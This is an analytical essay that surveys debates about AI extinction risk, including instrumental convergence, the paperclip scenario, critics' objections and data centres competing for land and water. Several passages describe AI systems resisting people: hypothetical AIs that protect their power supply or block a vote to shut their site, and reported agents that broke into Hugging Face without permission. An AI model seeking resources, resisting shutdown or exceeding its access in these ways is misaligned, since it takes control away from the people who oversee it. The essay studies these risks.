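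In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, the columnist Drew Clark explains the underlying idea to readers of a broadband trade publication without the paperclip example. He writes that almost any capable system with a goal would try to stay powered on, protect its objectives, acquire resources and improve itself, even with no desire to dominate. This is closer to Omohundro's argument than most of the September coverage, though Clark had joined an online seminar on AI alignment earlier in the year to understand such arguments better.

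### Would planning law stop the paperclip factories?

Walsh ranks five ways that AI might kill everyone by how likely he thinks they are, and puts the paperclip scenario, in which an AI turns the planet into factories, second from the bottom. He thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with power. He argues that the AI would need planning permission for the factories, and that if it got permission, there would be a public outcry, interest groups would go to court, and environmental activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. He writes that the world contains a lot of friction, and that even very intelligent agents can't simply impose their will on everyone else.

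This is a good objection to any version of the story that goes straight from a clever machine to a converted planet. The third step of the resource argument is that a capable enough AI could get what it wanted even if people objected. That step needs its own support, and Walsh names some of the people who would object.

The blogger Scott Alexander answers a related objection from Pinker, who had complained that people treat intelligence as a single quantity that extends from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander says his case needs only common sense. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point AI will surpass us. That may be a fair reply to someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming, but it doesn't answer Walsh, who supposes that the machine exists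 and asks how it would get past the courts.

The biophysicist Gregory Stock, who doesn't believe in AI doom, gives a better reply in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his book. He imagines how an AI with the goal of getting rid of people could do it. It would wait a hundred years while people handed it their vehicles, factories, homes, commerce and power grids because each worked better that way. Then, without warning, it would turn itself off, and the world would go dark. Nobody in this story refuses the AI permission for anything. Similarly, in Critch and Tsimerman's farmland story, the machines get most of the land through ordinary economic competition.

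The friction Walsh describes therefore protects people best against an AI that acts in the open while humans still run the courts. It also protects land better than computers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted without permission, and OpenAI took weeks to understand what they were doing. Neighbours would almost certainly notice an AI that spent three weeks building a factory, but the AI might not need a factory until it was strong enough to ignore them.

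### Does an AI have to want anything?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to give a different reason for not worrying. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls mainly arguing that AI could not want to kill us all unless it had wants, and he doubted that it had any. He now classes his old arguments as "layer-1", meaning the ones that occur to people when they first think about the subject and that others answered long ago. He has since joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute that Tsimerman set up. He still says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view. But if mathematicians could lower the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million (0.001 times the world's population).

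The usual reply to the objection is MIRI's example of the chess program Stockfish, which will still beat an opponent who insists that it doesn't really want to win. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss Stockfish in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and say that whether to call what it does "wanting" is "between you and your dictionary".

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that this dismisses the question too quickly. It argues that whether an AI is conscious, and really wants things, should affect how we predict it will act, and that much of the book's argument makes sense only if the machines become conscious. The objection is strong against a hostility scenario, because a machine that could suffer might come to resent its treatment, which is a reason for violence that Stockfish will never have. It is much weaker against the resource argument, in which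 the AI only has to keep choosing actions that bring it nearer to its goal. The agents in the Hugging Face attack persisted across many obstacles, and nobody had to know whether they were conscious to see that they would.

Another form of the objection is harder to answer. In the subtitle of his essay *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry answers "nothing much". The chess engine Stockfish is persistent during a game but doesn't look for another opponent after checkmate. If future systems are like this, they will have wants in the sense that MIRI needs for persistence, but not the open-ended kind that would keep them taking land.

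Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, draws on another blogger to argue that the paperclip example belongs to an earlier kind of AI. He says that before 2016 engineers could make a machine "want" something fairly directly, by rewarding it over millions of trials. In his account, this worked for video games, chess and Go, but the real world is too big and varied for it, and today's language models use a different technique. That may once have been a good reason to think the example out of date, but developers have since combined the two techniques. Alibaba's developers trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's research model had learned in training runs where prying into other systems sometimes earned rewards. Rewards shaped how both language models behaved in fairly complicated surroundings, though neither became a paperclip maximiser.

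### Data centres and cornfields

Steinberg wonders whether the fear is that AI will eat all the food, then rejects the idea because data centres consume water and electricity but "aren't loading up on bread". But a data centre can still reduce the food supply, because the land under it no longer grows wheat and the water that evaporates from its cooling system no longer reaches a crop.

Korecki and Carissimo (2026) take this competition seriously in *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre*, a philosophical essay that compares data centres with living things. They write that data centres compete with plants for space, water and sunlight, and with animals and humans for water and energy. Their example is Virginia, where cornfields are turning into what they call datafields. They also see no limit to the energy a data centre could use. If they are right, the physical part of the resource argument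 is already familiar from planning disputes, because computing uses resources people need to live and its demand for them has no natural limit.

Their essay also notes that the comparison is limited, because a data centre acts "without desire of its own" and can't reproduce unless people build another one, which they do willingly. Walsh calls data centres a present-day embodiment of the paperclip scenario, but he finds hope in people's growing resistance to them.

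If a town has 100 megawatts of electricity and a new data centre takes 80, household bills rise whether a company or an AI ordered the building. Who ordered it matters when the town votes to close the site. A company that built it to sell computing may sue, lobby or move elsewhere, and people can fight it with the same means. If an AI had sought the electricity for its own goal, closing the site would give it a reason to look for another source, and perhaps to stop the next vote. Growth that humans choose is therefore evidence that computing can crowd people out, but not that AI systems seek resources for themselves, so a new data centre doesn't confirm Omohundro's argument. In the reposted Q&A, a journalist writes that her paper's reporting doesn't support the idea that superintelligence will emerge and "pave over the Earth with datacentres".

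One kind of growth could still turn into the other. Critch and Russell's production web begins with firms whose owners choose every expansion, and it becomes dangerous when the owners can no longer reverse their choices. Stock is more cheerful on a related point. He writes that people already work day and night to build power stations, make chips and mine rare earths for AI, so a superintelligence would hardly want to lose such cheap servants. He also thinks AI would prefer the cold vacuum of space to a wet planet. But people's work would protect them only until robots could do the same jobs, and an AI in space could still collect the Sun's light before it reaches Earth.

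### Why the hostile machine persists

Familiarity must be part of the explanation. Steinberg knew nothing in particular about AI risk, and he thought of a war between household gadgets. Robot uprisings have appeared on stage and screen for a century, but there is no comparably famous story in which everyone starves because a machine needed the land.

Some critics blame the industry. Brown thinks its leaders took their ideas of AI partly from bad science fiction, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed. This might explain why so many people have heard of extinction by AI. It explains less well the version in which the AI is hostile, since Coxon wrote about power and resources and the best-known industry texts leave out hatred. Business Today also relays the point that warning people your product could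 kill them is not an obvious way to market it.

Sceptics also often use the hostile picture. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, describes the fear as a superintelligence that turns against its creators to wipe them out or enslave them, and compares this to the plot of a blockbuster. Lajoie and Sridhar, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, open with "a well-known Hollywood plotline", and Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* starts from "a popular sci-fi cliché" before arguing that killing everyone would be hard. The comparison is a fair response to headlines like the Daily Mail's, but showing that a plot is hackneyed doesn't answer an argument that doesn't use it. Marx's suspicion of the companies' motives and the practical difficulty of killing everyone are better objections that don't depend on the comparison.

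Ordinary language also makes it hard to avoid reading the AI as hostile. "Rogue" suggests a rebel, and even the Wall Street Journal's explainer, after setting aside *The Terminator*, describes a "malevolent" AI with a secret bioweapon. Verbs such as "attack" and "decide" bring to mind a human attacker, but an article that avoided them all would be very hard to read.

People may describe the danger as hostility mainly because an AI removing a threat looks much like an AI acting out of hatred. Someone killed by an AI protecting its power supply would probably see the same drones as someone killed out of spite. Skynet shows how easily an audience can mistake self-protection for hatred. The incidents people read about in 2026 were also break-ins by groups of agents, which look more like an uprising than a slow loss of farmland. If AI does harm people mainly by outbidding them for land and water,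 there may never be an attack, and the harm would be difficult to film.
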